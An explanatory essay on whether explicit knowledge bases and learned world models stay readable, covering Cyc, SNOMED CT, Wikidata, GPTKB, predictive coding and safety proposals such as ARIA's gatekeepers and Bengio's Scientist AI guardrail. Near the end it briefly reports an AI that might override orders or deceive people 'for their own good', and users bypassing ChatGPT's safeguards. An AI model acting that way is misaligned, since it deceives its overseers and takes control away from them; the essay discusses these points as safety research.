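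CGWM planned each game from the first picture alone, while LeWM could use a new one every five moves. CGWM solved 96.3% of the standard games with lava and 88.4% of games with three times as much, without further training.

However, LeWM had to learn the rules of each game, while CGWM received them. In the test with the moving door, the researchers gave CGWM new rules for the door, but LeWM had been trained only on the old door. The result is therefore a poor measure of which system learns better, but it does show a benefit of readable rules, since the researchers could change how the door worked without retraining the encoder.

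The approach needs a complete and correct set of rules for a deterministic world in which a single picture shows everything that matters. The encoder's task was also simple, because the grid had already divided each picture into cells. Images from a camera in a kitchen aren't divided this way, and they don't show people's reasons for acting.

Even in Two Rooms, the researchers needed 22 formulas for six kinds of object, and most of the formulas covered every cell or direction. They acknowledge that less complete knowledge may introduce reasoning shortcuts. For example, suppose lava and deep water each ended a game, the rules treated them alike, and the only label recorded whether the agent had died. The encoder could then swap their names and still fit every rule and label.

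## Do large explicit knowledge bases stay readable?

The grid games needed only 22 formulas for six kinds of object. Other projects have tried to record medical knowledge or everyday common sense in knowledge bases, which are collections of explicit statements that a program can search and reason with. These hold hundreds of thousands or millions of statements. People chose the names used in the older knowledge bases, so if these are hard to read, missing labels can't be the reason. They therefore help show how size alone affects readability.

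### Forty years of common sense

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the knowledge that people rarely bother to write down, such as that a horse has only one head. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how it works. Its staff wrote tens of millions of assertions by hand in CycL, a formal language that can express statements about other statements, such as what one person believes about another's plans. Each assertion belongs to one or more contexts, which determine where it holds. For example, Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world one. About 10,000 contexts have names.

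Cyc uses more than 1,100 specialised programs, called reasoners, to draw conclusions from its assertions. One stores chains of locations in advance, so Cyc can look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balances chemical equations.

Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's kind of reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling?

1. A daughter is a child and people love their children, so the person loves her.
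2. Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what, so the person knows that she is walking.
3. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

Cyc records every step of the argument and the source of every rule, and it can turn the argument into stilted but readable English. Anyone can follow the argument and object to it, for instance by pointing out that some people cry when they are happy.

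Nearly all of Cyc's rules are true only by default, so long arguments are less reliable than short ones. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, only 37% of these arguments would have every step right. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and gives priority to the more specific ones. For example, if Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, an argument based on his nationality leads to the answer that he speaks Spanish at home, but a more specific one based on his city leads to Basque. A reader who saw only the first argument would expect the wrong answer.

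Knowing what Cyc as a whole will conclude is much harder. Lenat and Marcus estimate that one step of reasoning from everything it knows could produce tens of billions of new statements, and a few more steps could produce trillions of trillions. Instead, Cyc usually reasons only when given a question. Even then, it cannot find some answers that follow from its assertions. It used to have a general theorem prover as a last resort, but the company turned it off in about 2013 after more than a million queries in a row had timed out there. A person would therefore have to know the reasoners as well as the assertions to predict whether Cyc will answer a question.

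The traces can still be useful. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc searched for causal chains that could explain why a mutation was associated with a disease. One chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis. It also predicted slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patients' records. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes another project with the clinic, which used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies. The system was meant to show why it had selected each patient.

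Lenat and Marcus propose combining Cyc with language models, so that Cyc can check the models' claims and supply reasons. Critics doubt that Cyc achieved enough to justify the money and work spent on it. Liu reports in *Cyc* that the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years and produced 30 million rules, but finds no evidence of general intelligence. Liu also criticises the secrecy of the company behind Cyc. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which quotes Liu's essay, recalls Lenat's prediction that Cyc would begin to learn by reading once it had enough hand-written knowledge. Lenat repeatedly said that a breakthrough was near, but it never came.

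This criticism doesn't refute the claim about traces, because a system can be readable without being intelligent. But the secrecy limits what outsiders can confirm. The size is also a problem, since one person reading an assertion a minute would need about 240 working years to read 30 million of them.

### Rules that change every year

XCON was a much narrower system, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to work out the configuration of each computer a customer ordered. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

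Each XCON rule had conditions and actions. In a simplified example, if a disk drive has no cabinet and a cabinet has room, the rule puts the drive in that cabinet. The action changes a shared list of facts about the order, and any rule whose conditions now match the list can run next. Editing the disk rule can therefore affect a rule about cables or power supplies, even if the disk rule doesn't refer to it.

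*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier. Some turnover is inevitable when a company keeps changing its products, but a person who had learned all the rules would be out of date on about half of them a year later.

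### How losing a finger became losing a hand

Health care providers in over fifty countries use SNOMED CT, a medical terminology (*Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*). It defines concepts with axioms, which are statements in a restricted logic that lets a computer work out which concepts fall under which others. In *Debugging SNOMED CT Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008) examined the January 2005 release, which had 379,704 axioms.

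That logic couldn't express the general rule that a part of a part is also a part of the whole. The designers worked around this by using three concepts for each body part. For the hand, these are the entire hand, the parts of the hand, and "hand structure", which covers both. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn give a small example of what can go wrong, which comes down to four entries:

1. An amputation of the finger is an amputation whose site is a finger structure.
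2. An amputation of the hand is an amputation whose site is a hand structure.
3. Every finger structure is a part of the hand.
4. Every part of the hand is a hand structure.

Entries 3 and 4 imply that every finger structure is a hand structure. An amputation at a finger structure is therefore also an amputation at a hand structure, which entry 2 defines as an amputation of the hand. The computer infers that everyone who has had a finger amputated has had a hand amputated.

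Each entry looks plausible, and the same pattern often gives correct results. If we replace "amputation" with "injury", the entries correctly imply that an injury to the finger is an injury to the hand. The first two entries are wrong because they should refer to the entire finger and the entire hand. A reader of entry 1 could notice this mistake only if they knew how the other entries use the word "structure".

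Six axioms in the real release led to the same false conclusion. A search for patients who had lost a hand would also have returned patients who had lost only a finger. In *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*, Héja, Surján and Varga (2008) found that the terminology also mixed "is a kind of" with other relations elsewhere, mostly "is part of".

### Reading an entry, tracing an answer, predicting the whole

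A clinician could read any of the four entries without help. Tracing the false conclusion back to its causes is harder, but software can do it. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn's method looks for a smallest set of axioms that still implies a given conclusion. A version that removed axioms one at a time hadn't finished after 24 hours. A faster version first picked out the 57 axioms that could be relevant, then found the six responsible ones in about half a second.

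In a larger sample of conclusions, 78% of the explanations had ten axioms or fewer, although the longest had 36. More than a third of the sampled conclusions about clinical findings had more than one explanation, so correcting the axioms in one explanation might leave the conclusion in place.

People can trace a conclusion only after they suspect it, and more than five million conclusions of this type followed from the 2005 release. Checking them at one a minute would take about 40 working years. So people could read the entries and trace the answers without knowing what the terminology as a whole implied.

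Automated checks miss some mistakes too. In *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance*, Wei and Bodenreider (2010) describe a missing link and a duplicate concept that human reviewers found after the logic software had missed them. Neither kind of mistake necessarily creates a logical contradiction. Even a correct conclusion can surprise a user. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* warns that a researcher who searches for diabetes may not want gestational diabetes, even if the hierarchy includes it.

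### Ten million contradictions in Wikidata

Wikidata, a public knowledge base that anyone can edit, had over 113 million items in August 2024. It organises them with two main relations, "instance of" and "subclass of". Editors can also declare two classes disjoint, meaning that nothing should belong to both, but Wikidata doesn't enforce this.

In *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) checked all 7,027 pairs of classes that editors had declared disjoint. They found 86,042 violations by classes and nearly 10 million by individual items. Items are counted once for each declaration they break, so the item violations affect at most about 9% of Wikidata's items. But the check misses most pairs of classes that are disjoint in the real world, because editors haven't declared them disjoint.

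A single mistake near the top of the hierarchy can cause thousands of violations. Editors had used "gene" both for a sequence of information, which is abstract, and for a physical molecule. "Gene" was a subclass of "abstract entity", while more than 10,000 of its subclasses were also subclasses of "concrete object". The editors of those subclasses could have written reasonable entries without realising that they contradicted a statement several levels up.

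Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, sampled items from six fields and checked how the items used Wikidata's two main relations. In most fields, at least 40% of the items were part of an inconsistent structure, and in fields such as genetics and geography the share was between 80% and nearly 100%. A reader therefore can't rely on "subclass of" having the same meaning everywhere. These figures don't measure how much of Wikidata is false, because the rules were very strict and counted harmless extra links as errors.

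### When a language model chooses the names

Language models can now produce knowledge bases far faster than people can. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about the named things in its answers, and so on. The process took 27 hours and about $3,500, and produced GPTKB, a knowledge base of 101 million facts such as (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize).

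The names were ordinary words, but the language model didn't use them consistently. It produced 788,000 relation names, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf" for the same relation. The river Elbe appeared under five names, with a length of 1,094 km under three and 1,091 km under the other two. A person who looked up one of these names would find a readable entry and have no reason to suspect that there were four more.

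Merging similar names created new problems. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined a later version, built from GPT-4.1. The software had merged "founder" with "founder of", which have opposite meanings, so a reader couldn't tell from the relation who had founded what. One television series had its IMDb identification number listed under "hasMethod". Only 16% of marriages appeared in the entries of both spouses. About 75% of the facts were true. If errors were independent, an answer combining five facts would have all five right only 24% of the time.

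Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, tried to fix the names while building the knowledge base. Each entity now has a number and a short description. When a name comes up, the software gives a language model the fact that contains the name, along with similar existing entities, and the model checks whether the name refers to one of them. This keeps Munich the city separate from *Munich* the film. The software was right in 98% of mergers between entities with the same name, but wrong in 9% of mergers between entities with different names.

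An automated judge rated 92.8% of the facts true when it could see the entity's description, but only 80% when it couldn't. So even a correct, familiar name was often not enough to identify what a fact was about.

Users of GPTKB 2.0 can click on "The Big Apple" and see which fact and candidates led the language model to merge it with New York City. This makes mistakes easier to investigate, but the trace doesn't show how the model chose among the candidates.

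### The case for tools and teamwork

People can use a knowledge base without predicting everything it implies. XCON handled tens of thousands of orders, and SNOMED CT spread to dozens of countries despite errors like the one about fingers. As with large computer programs, different people can look after different parts, and tools can show them which parts need attention.

Tools can greatly reduce the work of checking a large knowledge base. In Wikidata, Doğan and Patel-Schneider traced the violations to 14,480 entries at the top of each affected branch, and nearly three-quarters of those came from the mistake about genes. One person spending ten minutes on each entry could examine them all in a little over a working year, while spending one minute on each of 10 million violations would take about 80 working years. Cyc's software warns staff when a new assertion seems to contradict an old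 one. Often both are true in different contexts, such as different years, and staff can then assign each to its own context.

Good conventions also help, because a reader who learns a pattern once can apply it many times. *Structural Patterns under X-Rays* counted 852 patterns in SNOMED CT, far fewer than its hundreds of thousands of concepts but still a lot to learn. It also cites research showing that parts of a knowledge base that follow no explicit pattern tend to have more defects.

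This is a good argument for systems whose users can notice and repair errors as they arise. A surgeon would quickly question a record that listed a missing hand instead of a missing finger. The argument is weaker where nobody looks at individual results, as in a statistical study of thousands of patients. Adding people doesn't always help either. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work was less coherent.

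### From hand-written facts to learned probabilities

A learned probabilistic model could be easier or harder to read than these systems. Training compares the model's predictions with data, which could expose the kind of false conclusions that SNOMED CT's editors never checked. A single learning algorithm might also be more consistent than Wikidata's thousands of volunteers. Wikidata's error rates are therefore a poor guide to a learned model's.

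Tracing an answer would probably be harder in a probabilistic model, though. In SNOMED CT's logic, the six axioms about amputation are a complete explanation because no other axiom can overturn what they imply. Cyc's default rules don't offer that guarantee, since a more specific argument can override a general one. In a probabilistic model, almost anything can change the answer a little, as with the many possible causes of wet grass, so a short list of rules may leave out much of what produced the answer.

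A learner could also make an error like the amputation one, by combining relations that work well separately into a false conclusion. But people recognised the amputation error because the concepts had names and they knew that losing a finger isn't the same as losing a hand. If they had read only that every z41 is a z17, they wouldn't have noticed anything wrong.

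## Would a brain-scale predictive-coding model be readable?

A machine that learned about the world as the brain does might create millions of variables like z41, and no editor would name them. Predictive coding is an influential theory of how the brain learns. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed in the 1990s. In this version, the visual cortex is a hierarchy of areas, and each level predicts the activity of the level below. The lower level sends back the errors in that prediction, and the higher level uses them to correct its estimates. This fits the anatomy, since every area of the neocortex that sends signals up to another area also receives signals back from it.

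### One unit settles

Take a single unit with activity x. The level above predicts that x will be p. The unit in turn predicts that a unit below it, with activity y, will be w × x, where w is a learned weight. This gives two errors:

own error = x − p

error below = y − w × x

Each error has a precision, which is one divided by its variance, so reliable signals count for more. The network tries to reduce its energy, which is half the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by its precision. It changes x quickly and w slowly:

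change in x = α × (precision below × w × error below − own precision × own error)

change in w = η × precision below × error below × x

Here α and η are step sizes. A full network has many units per level and usually passes the predictions through a nonlinear function.

Suppose y is a reading of 9 from the lawn's moisture sensor, w is 3, p is 1 and x starts at 2. Both precisions are 1 and α is 0.1, so x increases by 0.1 × (3 × 3 − 1), or 0.8.

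| | x | Own error | Prediction for the sensor | Error below | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| After | 2.8 | 1.8 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The unit now stays at 2.8, because the pull from below (3 × 0.6) equals the pull from above (1.8). If η is 0.01, the weight then rises from 3 to about 3.017. With a noisier sensor, at a precision of only 0.1, the unit would have settled at 1.95, closer to the value predicted by the level above.

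### What the numbers tell a reader

In this small network, a reader can see each level's prediction, the size of its error and how much weight it gave the evidence. An ordinary neural network has no separate numbers for these. But the numbers don't show what x represents, because the arithmetic would be the same whether x tracked wet grass or a dripping gutter.

At the lowest level, a prediction is a set of pixels or sensor readings, so people can look at it. *Predictive Coding* (2021) points out that the errors at higher levels are all in the network's own latent variables. Someone who reads that unit 212 was 0.6 higher than expected learns little without knowing what unit 212 stands for.

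Researchers have worked out what some units near the input respond to. *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025) notes that Rao and Ballard's three-level network developed units like the simple cells of the visual cortex, which respond to edges and bars at a particular angle. The network also reproduced some of the ways the surrounding image affects a cell's response. But neuroscientists already knew what simple cells do, so they knew what to look for.

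The predictive-coding networks that researchers have scaled up reveal less than the theory suggests. In *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024) fixed every precision at 1, so the precisions can't show which signals the network treats as more reliable. In their image classifiers, each layer also predicts the next one towards the label, which is the opposite direction to Rao and Ballard's network. During training, the researchers hold the image fixed at one end and the correct label at the other.

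When the trained classifier sees a new image without a label, it can make every prediction match exactly, so all the prediction errors are zero even if it has mistaken a dog for a cat. The result is then the same as in an ordinary neural network. Pinchetti and colleagues also tested networks that predict the image from hidden causes, and in those the errors would still be informative.

### Learning the same weights as backpropagation

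Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which sends the output error back through every layer to work out how much each weight contributed to it. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain can do this, because each weight would need information from distant layers. Predictive coding needs information only from neighbouring layers, but researchers showed in 2017 that it can approximate backpropagation. They have since found conditions under which the two are identical.

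Backpropagation and predictive coding give different weight updates in the sensor example. Backpropagation would pass the top level's 1 straight through, predict 3 for the sensor, find an error of 6 and change the weight in proportion to 6. Predictive coding first lets x settle at 2.8, which leaves an error of 0.6, and then changes the weight in proportion to 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68. The settled energy is 1.8, which equals the ordinary loss (½ × 6² = 18) divided by 1 + 3² = 10.

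In *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) proved that in linear networks with suitably scaled weights, this divisor approaches 1 as the network becomes much wider than it is deep. Predictive coding then makes the same weight changes as backpropagation. They also found nearly perfect agreement between the two methods in wide nonlinear networks, including small transformers, as long as the activities had time to settle. They suggest that the brain could be in this regime, since the cortex has six layers and each neuron has 5,000 to 10,000 synapses.

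If predictive coding and backpropagation make the same changes to the same starting weights, they produce the same network, so training with predictive coding doesn't make it easier to read. The experiments lasted only 100 training steps, though, and small differences could grow over a longer run. Predictive coding may therefore learn different units in practice, but nothing in its learning rule makes those units more likely to match human concepts.

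### From five layers to ImageNet

Pinchetti and colleagues compared several versions of predictive coding with backpropagation on small photographs. These are the best accuracies for each, in per cent:

| Network | CIFAR-10, predictive coding | CIFAR-10, backpropagation | Tiny ImageNet, predictive coding | Tiny ImageNet, backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 |
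| VGG-7 | 88.4 | 89.9 | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| VGG-9 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 41.6 | 45.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.4 | 93.2 | 16.0 | 58.0 |

The number in each network's name is its number of layers. Backpropagation did best with the deepest network, while predictive coding did far worse with it. In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025) traced the problem partly to errors that become exponentially unbalanced between layers. Their fixes brought the performance of deeper predictive-coding networks close to that of backpropagation.

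In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained networks of up to 128 layers by rescaling the weights. The networks reached about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 89% on pictures of clothing, both easy tasks. Settling to the lowest energy remained a problem because it can take many more steps in deeper networks. *Error Highways* (2026) presents another way to keep error signals from fading in very deep networks.

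*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, June 2026) reported the first predictive-coding benchmark on full-size ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from the ten-layer network's top five guesses for 13.2% of test images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. This is a large advance on Tiny ImageNet, but the network still only classifies images and doesn't predict what will happen next.

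*Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) describes networks that predict what comes next in natural video. Each level has one neural network that encodes its input and another that predicts future input. The researchers compared the main version with brain scans of people looking at 515 photographs, and tested it against two standard vision networks in each of seven brain regions. It matched the brain significantly better in seven of these 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

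The comparison measures whether pairs of photographs that produce similar responses in the model also do so in the brain. People might find it easier to understand a model that represents images as they do, but a model can do well on this measure without any of its units having a counterpart in the brain, let alone a name in English. Two stricter versions, which subtract the prediction from the input as in Rao and Ballard's theory, did worse than the standard networks in 21 of 28 comparisons. The main version, which matched the brain best, departs from that theory by leaving out the subtraction.

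Most of this work measures accuracy, stability or similarity to the brain, and gives little information about what individual units stand for. Rao and colleagues argue that AI would be more interpretable if it had a hierarchical world model, separate networks for choosing actions, and a memory for particular events. Someone inspecting such a system could at least tell its predictions from its decisions. But Rao and colleagues also say that each prediction network in the hierarchy could be a transformer, in which case that person would still have to interpret a transformer at every level.

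### A world model without labels

Steven Byrnes, who debated Wentworth's post about labels, studies the safety of "brain-like AGI". This is a future AI that works on principles similar to the human brain's and can do what people do, such as inventing technology or running a company. Byrnes thinks more than 90% of the human brain, including the whole cortex, starts without useful knowledge and learns it during life. The learning algorithm may be simple enough for programmers to write, but the model it produces would be enormous, and nobody would have chosen what its variables mean.

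Byrnes imagines something like a Bayesian network with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections. In one connection, node 1,984,357 might imply node 9,238,572 with a strength of 0.16. This might mean that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but a reader would see only the numbers. A plan would be a list of a few thousand of these nodes.

The model would also keep changing. Byrnes estimates that a person consults their world model about five times a second and edits it about as often. At that rate, an AI active for 16 hours would make 288,000 edits. Checking them at a minute each would take one person about 2.4 working years. A company could pause its AI while people caught up, but Byrnes expects it would lose out to competitors that didn't. According to the summary in *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, the 2026 revision of Byrnes's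 series emphasizes these problems of scale, continual learning and competition more than before.

One critic replied that a brain-like world model should still be easier to understand than a system that also includes a large learned policy, the part that chooses actions. Each unit in such a policy may be involved in several unrelated jobs. If the world model is separate, developers could also use it to simulate what would happen if the AI followed a policy, and discard the policy if many people died in the simulation.

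Byrnes accepts that other designs could be harder to interpret, but doubts that this helps unless someone has a workable plan for reading the model. The simulated future would be a list of unlabelled nodes, so the developers would first have to find the ones that represent people dying. They could watch the simulation if it predicted every pixel, as they can with AXIOM's games, but an agent that plans a year ahead probably won't imagine every second of that year, just as a person planning a career doesn't.

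Another commenter suggested training small predictors that take the world model's activity as input and answer questions people understand, such as what will happen to the Earth's climate. People then wouldn't need to read the AI's thoughts directly. Byrnes revised the text to discuss this option. It would save people from labelling everything, but they would have to think of the right questions in advance and find some way to check the answers about situations that had never happened.

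### Labelling 100 million variables

The designers of recursive cortical networks propose that each cortical column represents one variable. The human cortex has on the order of 100 million of the smallest columns, so a model on this scale might have 100 million variables. Labelling them at one minute each would take one person about 830 working years.

A thousand people could finish this in ten months, which is less total work than the 2,000 person-years Cyc reportedly took. But a minute per variable may be enough only to look at a few situations that activate it and think of a name, not to check whether the name fits in other situations. At an hour per variable, the work would take 50,000 working years. People would also need to read the connections between variables. If each variable had 100, as in Byrnes's example, there would be 10 billion connections, and reading them at a minute each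 would take about 83,000 working years.

Several features of the brain could reduce the work:

- **Sparse activity.** If only 1% of the variables are active at once, a reader who wants to understand one moment can ignore the other 99%. That still leaves a million variables, or about eight working years. A plan with 3,000 variables would take 50 hours. Sparse activity therefore helps people trace a particular decision, but they would need to know about the inactive variables to predict what the AI would do elsewhere.
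- **Hierarchy.** Many low-level variables may be copies of the same feature at different places in the image. Suppose half of the 100 million are visual features that each appear at 1,000 places. If one label can cover all the copies, that half takes only five months. The other half would still take more than 400 working years, and it would include the abstract concepts that are hardest to name.
- **Known anatomy.** Neuroscientists know roughly which areas of the cortex deal with vision, movement or faces. Engineers who copied this layout would know where to look for each kind of variable. But if Byrnes is right that the cortex learns nearly everything during life, the layout can only narrow down the subject. It might show that a variable has to do with faces, but not whose face it represents.

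People could also prepare some of the names in advance. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, Byrnes proposes building the largest possible open-source, human-readable world model, an idea that began as a suggestion to buy Cyc. Researchers could then try to match the AI's variables to the named entries in this model, perhaps with automated labelling. This should work best for familiar things such as tyres and hubcaps, since a concept that the AI had invented would have no matching entry.

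The labels would also need updating. If 1% of the variables changed meaning each month, people would have to redo a million labels. At a minute each, that would take 100 people working full time, assuming they already knew which variables had changed.

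## What would a structured world model offer safety that an interpreted neural network does not?

So much labelling would be easier to justify if it let people show that an AI system was safe. Several safety proposals depend on a world model that people can audit, though their requirements for the model differ.

### Proving what a system won't do

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model predicts how the system's outputs would affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model lets the verifier check, for example, whether a robot would hit anyone. Without it, the verifier could check only how outputs depend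 on inputs, such as whether the robot brakes when its camera produces a certain pattern of pixels.

A delivery robot might travel at 1 metre per second and need a second to stop. In its world model, pedestrians can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The gap between the robot and a pedestrian can therefore shrink by at most 3 metres in a second. If the robot always brakes when someone comes within 3 metres, it will have stopped by the time they could reach it. This holds even if an unreadable neural network steers the robot, as long as the braking rule can override the network.

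The proof has to cover a set of possible pedestrian behaviours rather than predict where any pedestrian will go. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately might be impossible to read. The approach makes this robot so cautious that it would hardly move on a busy pavement.

They want proofs because tests can miss rare or hidden failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

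The specification can be as hard to write as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from none at all to one that encodes everything people might want. A specification near the middle states a rule as a logical formula and uses neural networks to recognise the human concepts in it, such as "person". The guarantee then depends on networks that nobody has interpreted, and a network can satisfy every rule while using the wrong concept, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

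### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into making such guarantees practical, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

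In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for the job and moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann has taken over as director from Dalrymple, who is now a technical adviser. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely.

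ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of projects on systems where software controls physical processes. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. An earlier US defence programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes AI can change that.

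Software is relatively easy to model accurately, because the code is already an exact description of much of what the verifier has to model. Physical and commercial systems have no such description. One team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain while building its models. The change of focus therefore mostly postpones the hardest part of the original idea, which is building an accurate and readable model of the world outside a computer.

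If AI agents write the proofs and software checks them, people mainly have to audit the specification and the assumptions. This would be a much smaller job than reading everything, but auditors would have to do it well, because the proof checker can't detect a false assumption about the world. Ammann wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

### A system that only answers questions

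*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and co-authors, proposes a Scientist AI that would come up with causal theories itself. Each theory would have a probability given the data, and a neural network would answer questions by averaging over the theories. The system would output only probabilities and have no goals of its own.

One use would be as a guardrail on another AI. Suppose that AI proposes adding a new chemical to a town's water supply, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 2% chance of serious harm. These invented numbers show how the average might work:

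| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemical breaks down quickly | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| It breaks down slowly | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| It builds up in the body | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The total is about 6%, so the guardrail blocks the action, even though the risk is only 0.1% under the most probable theory. A person who reads the theories can see that most of the risk comes from the last one and can order a test to find out whether the chemical builds up.

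If the system never finds the last theory, the other two would share all the probability, the estimated risk would be about 1.2%, and the guardrail would allow the action. Bengio and co-authors compare the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They propose giving the system every theory that human scientists have already suggested, which would help with known dangers but not new ones.

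They also warn that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. In the short term, they plan to build the guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model to generate hypotheses. People could read those hypotheses, but the model generating them would be a neural network much like the ones the guardrail is supposed to monitor.

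### Harm as surprise

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, want an AI's world model to contain models of other people's world models. In active inference, a person's model describes how things should go from that person's point of view, so it holds their preferences as well as their expectations. The proposal defines harm as

harm = −log P(d)

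where d is the data the person has, including what they observe, and P(d) is the probability that their own model gives it. Data with a probability of 0.5 mean a harm of 0.69, and data with a probability of 0.01 mean a harm of 4.6. As an illustration, the paper sketches a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, in which an AI infers how much harm each person is suffering and acts to keep it low.

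Under this definition, someone who has come to expect mistreatment might count as unharmed by it, while a wonderful surprise could count as harm. The definition could avoid both results only if the person's model gave a high probability to whatever they would welcome, however unlikely it was. The AI would also need an accurate model of each person's mind, and mental variables are among the hardest to ground, since a photograph of a mug doesn't even establish who owns it.

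Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that such an AI might override people's explicit orders, or deceive them for their own good. They suggest limiting what it can do until it understands people well enough. They require its models to be interpretable, but say that nobody has yet developed agents that can learn models of other minds. They cite AXIOM as a working example of some of their principles, but it models only coloured objects.

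### If the model is wrong

A proof of safety depends on the accuracy of its world model. A child running at 4 metres per second can close a 5-metre gap before the delivery robot stops, and someone can step out from behind a van a metre away. If the world model leaves out both events, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover them. Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to the objection that the real world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough.

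The guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee that covers n steps still holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this is 90% if ε is 0.0001 but only 37% if ε is 0.001. ε is hard to estimate because the most dangerous errors may be ones that nobody has thought of. Ammann's plan includes software that compares new observations with the model and reports anomalies. This could make the robot more careful after it has seen one fast child, but it might be too late to protect that child.

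Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a good model of the world. If such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But this doesn't show that people could read them, since the accurate model might exist only in the weights of a neural network.

Their most persuasive reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Anyone can object to a stated walking speed of "2 metres per second", but an assumption hidden in training data may never be discussed. People still have to recognise a false assumption when they see it, which is easy with walking speeds but was hard with the SNOMED CT entries that implied that anyone who had lost a finger had lost a hand.

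### Reading the network instead

The alternative is to interpret the neural networks that developers already use. This long seemed unpromising because many neurons respond to unrelated things. In one well-known image model, one neuron fired for both cats' faces and car bonnets. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in each neuron. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders, extra networks that translate a network's activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

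In late 2026, several researchers argued that the neurons had been readable all along. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published that October, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

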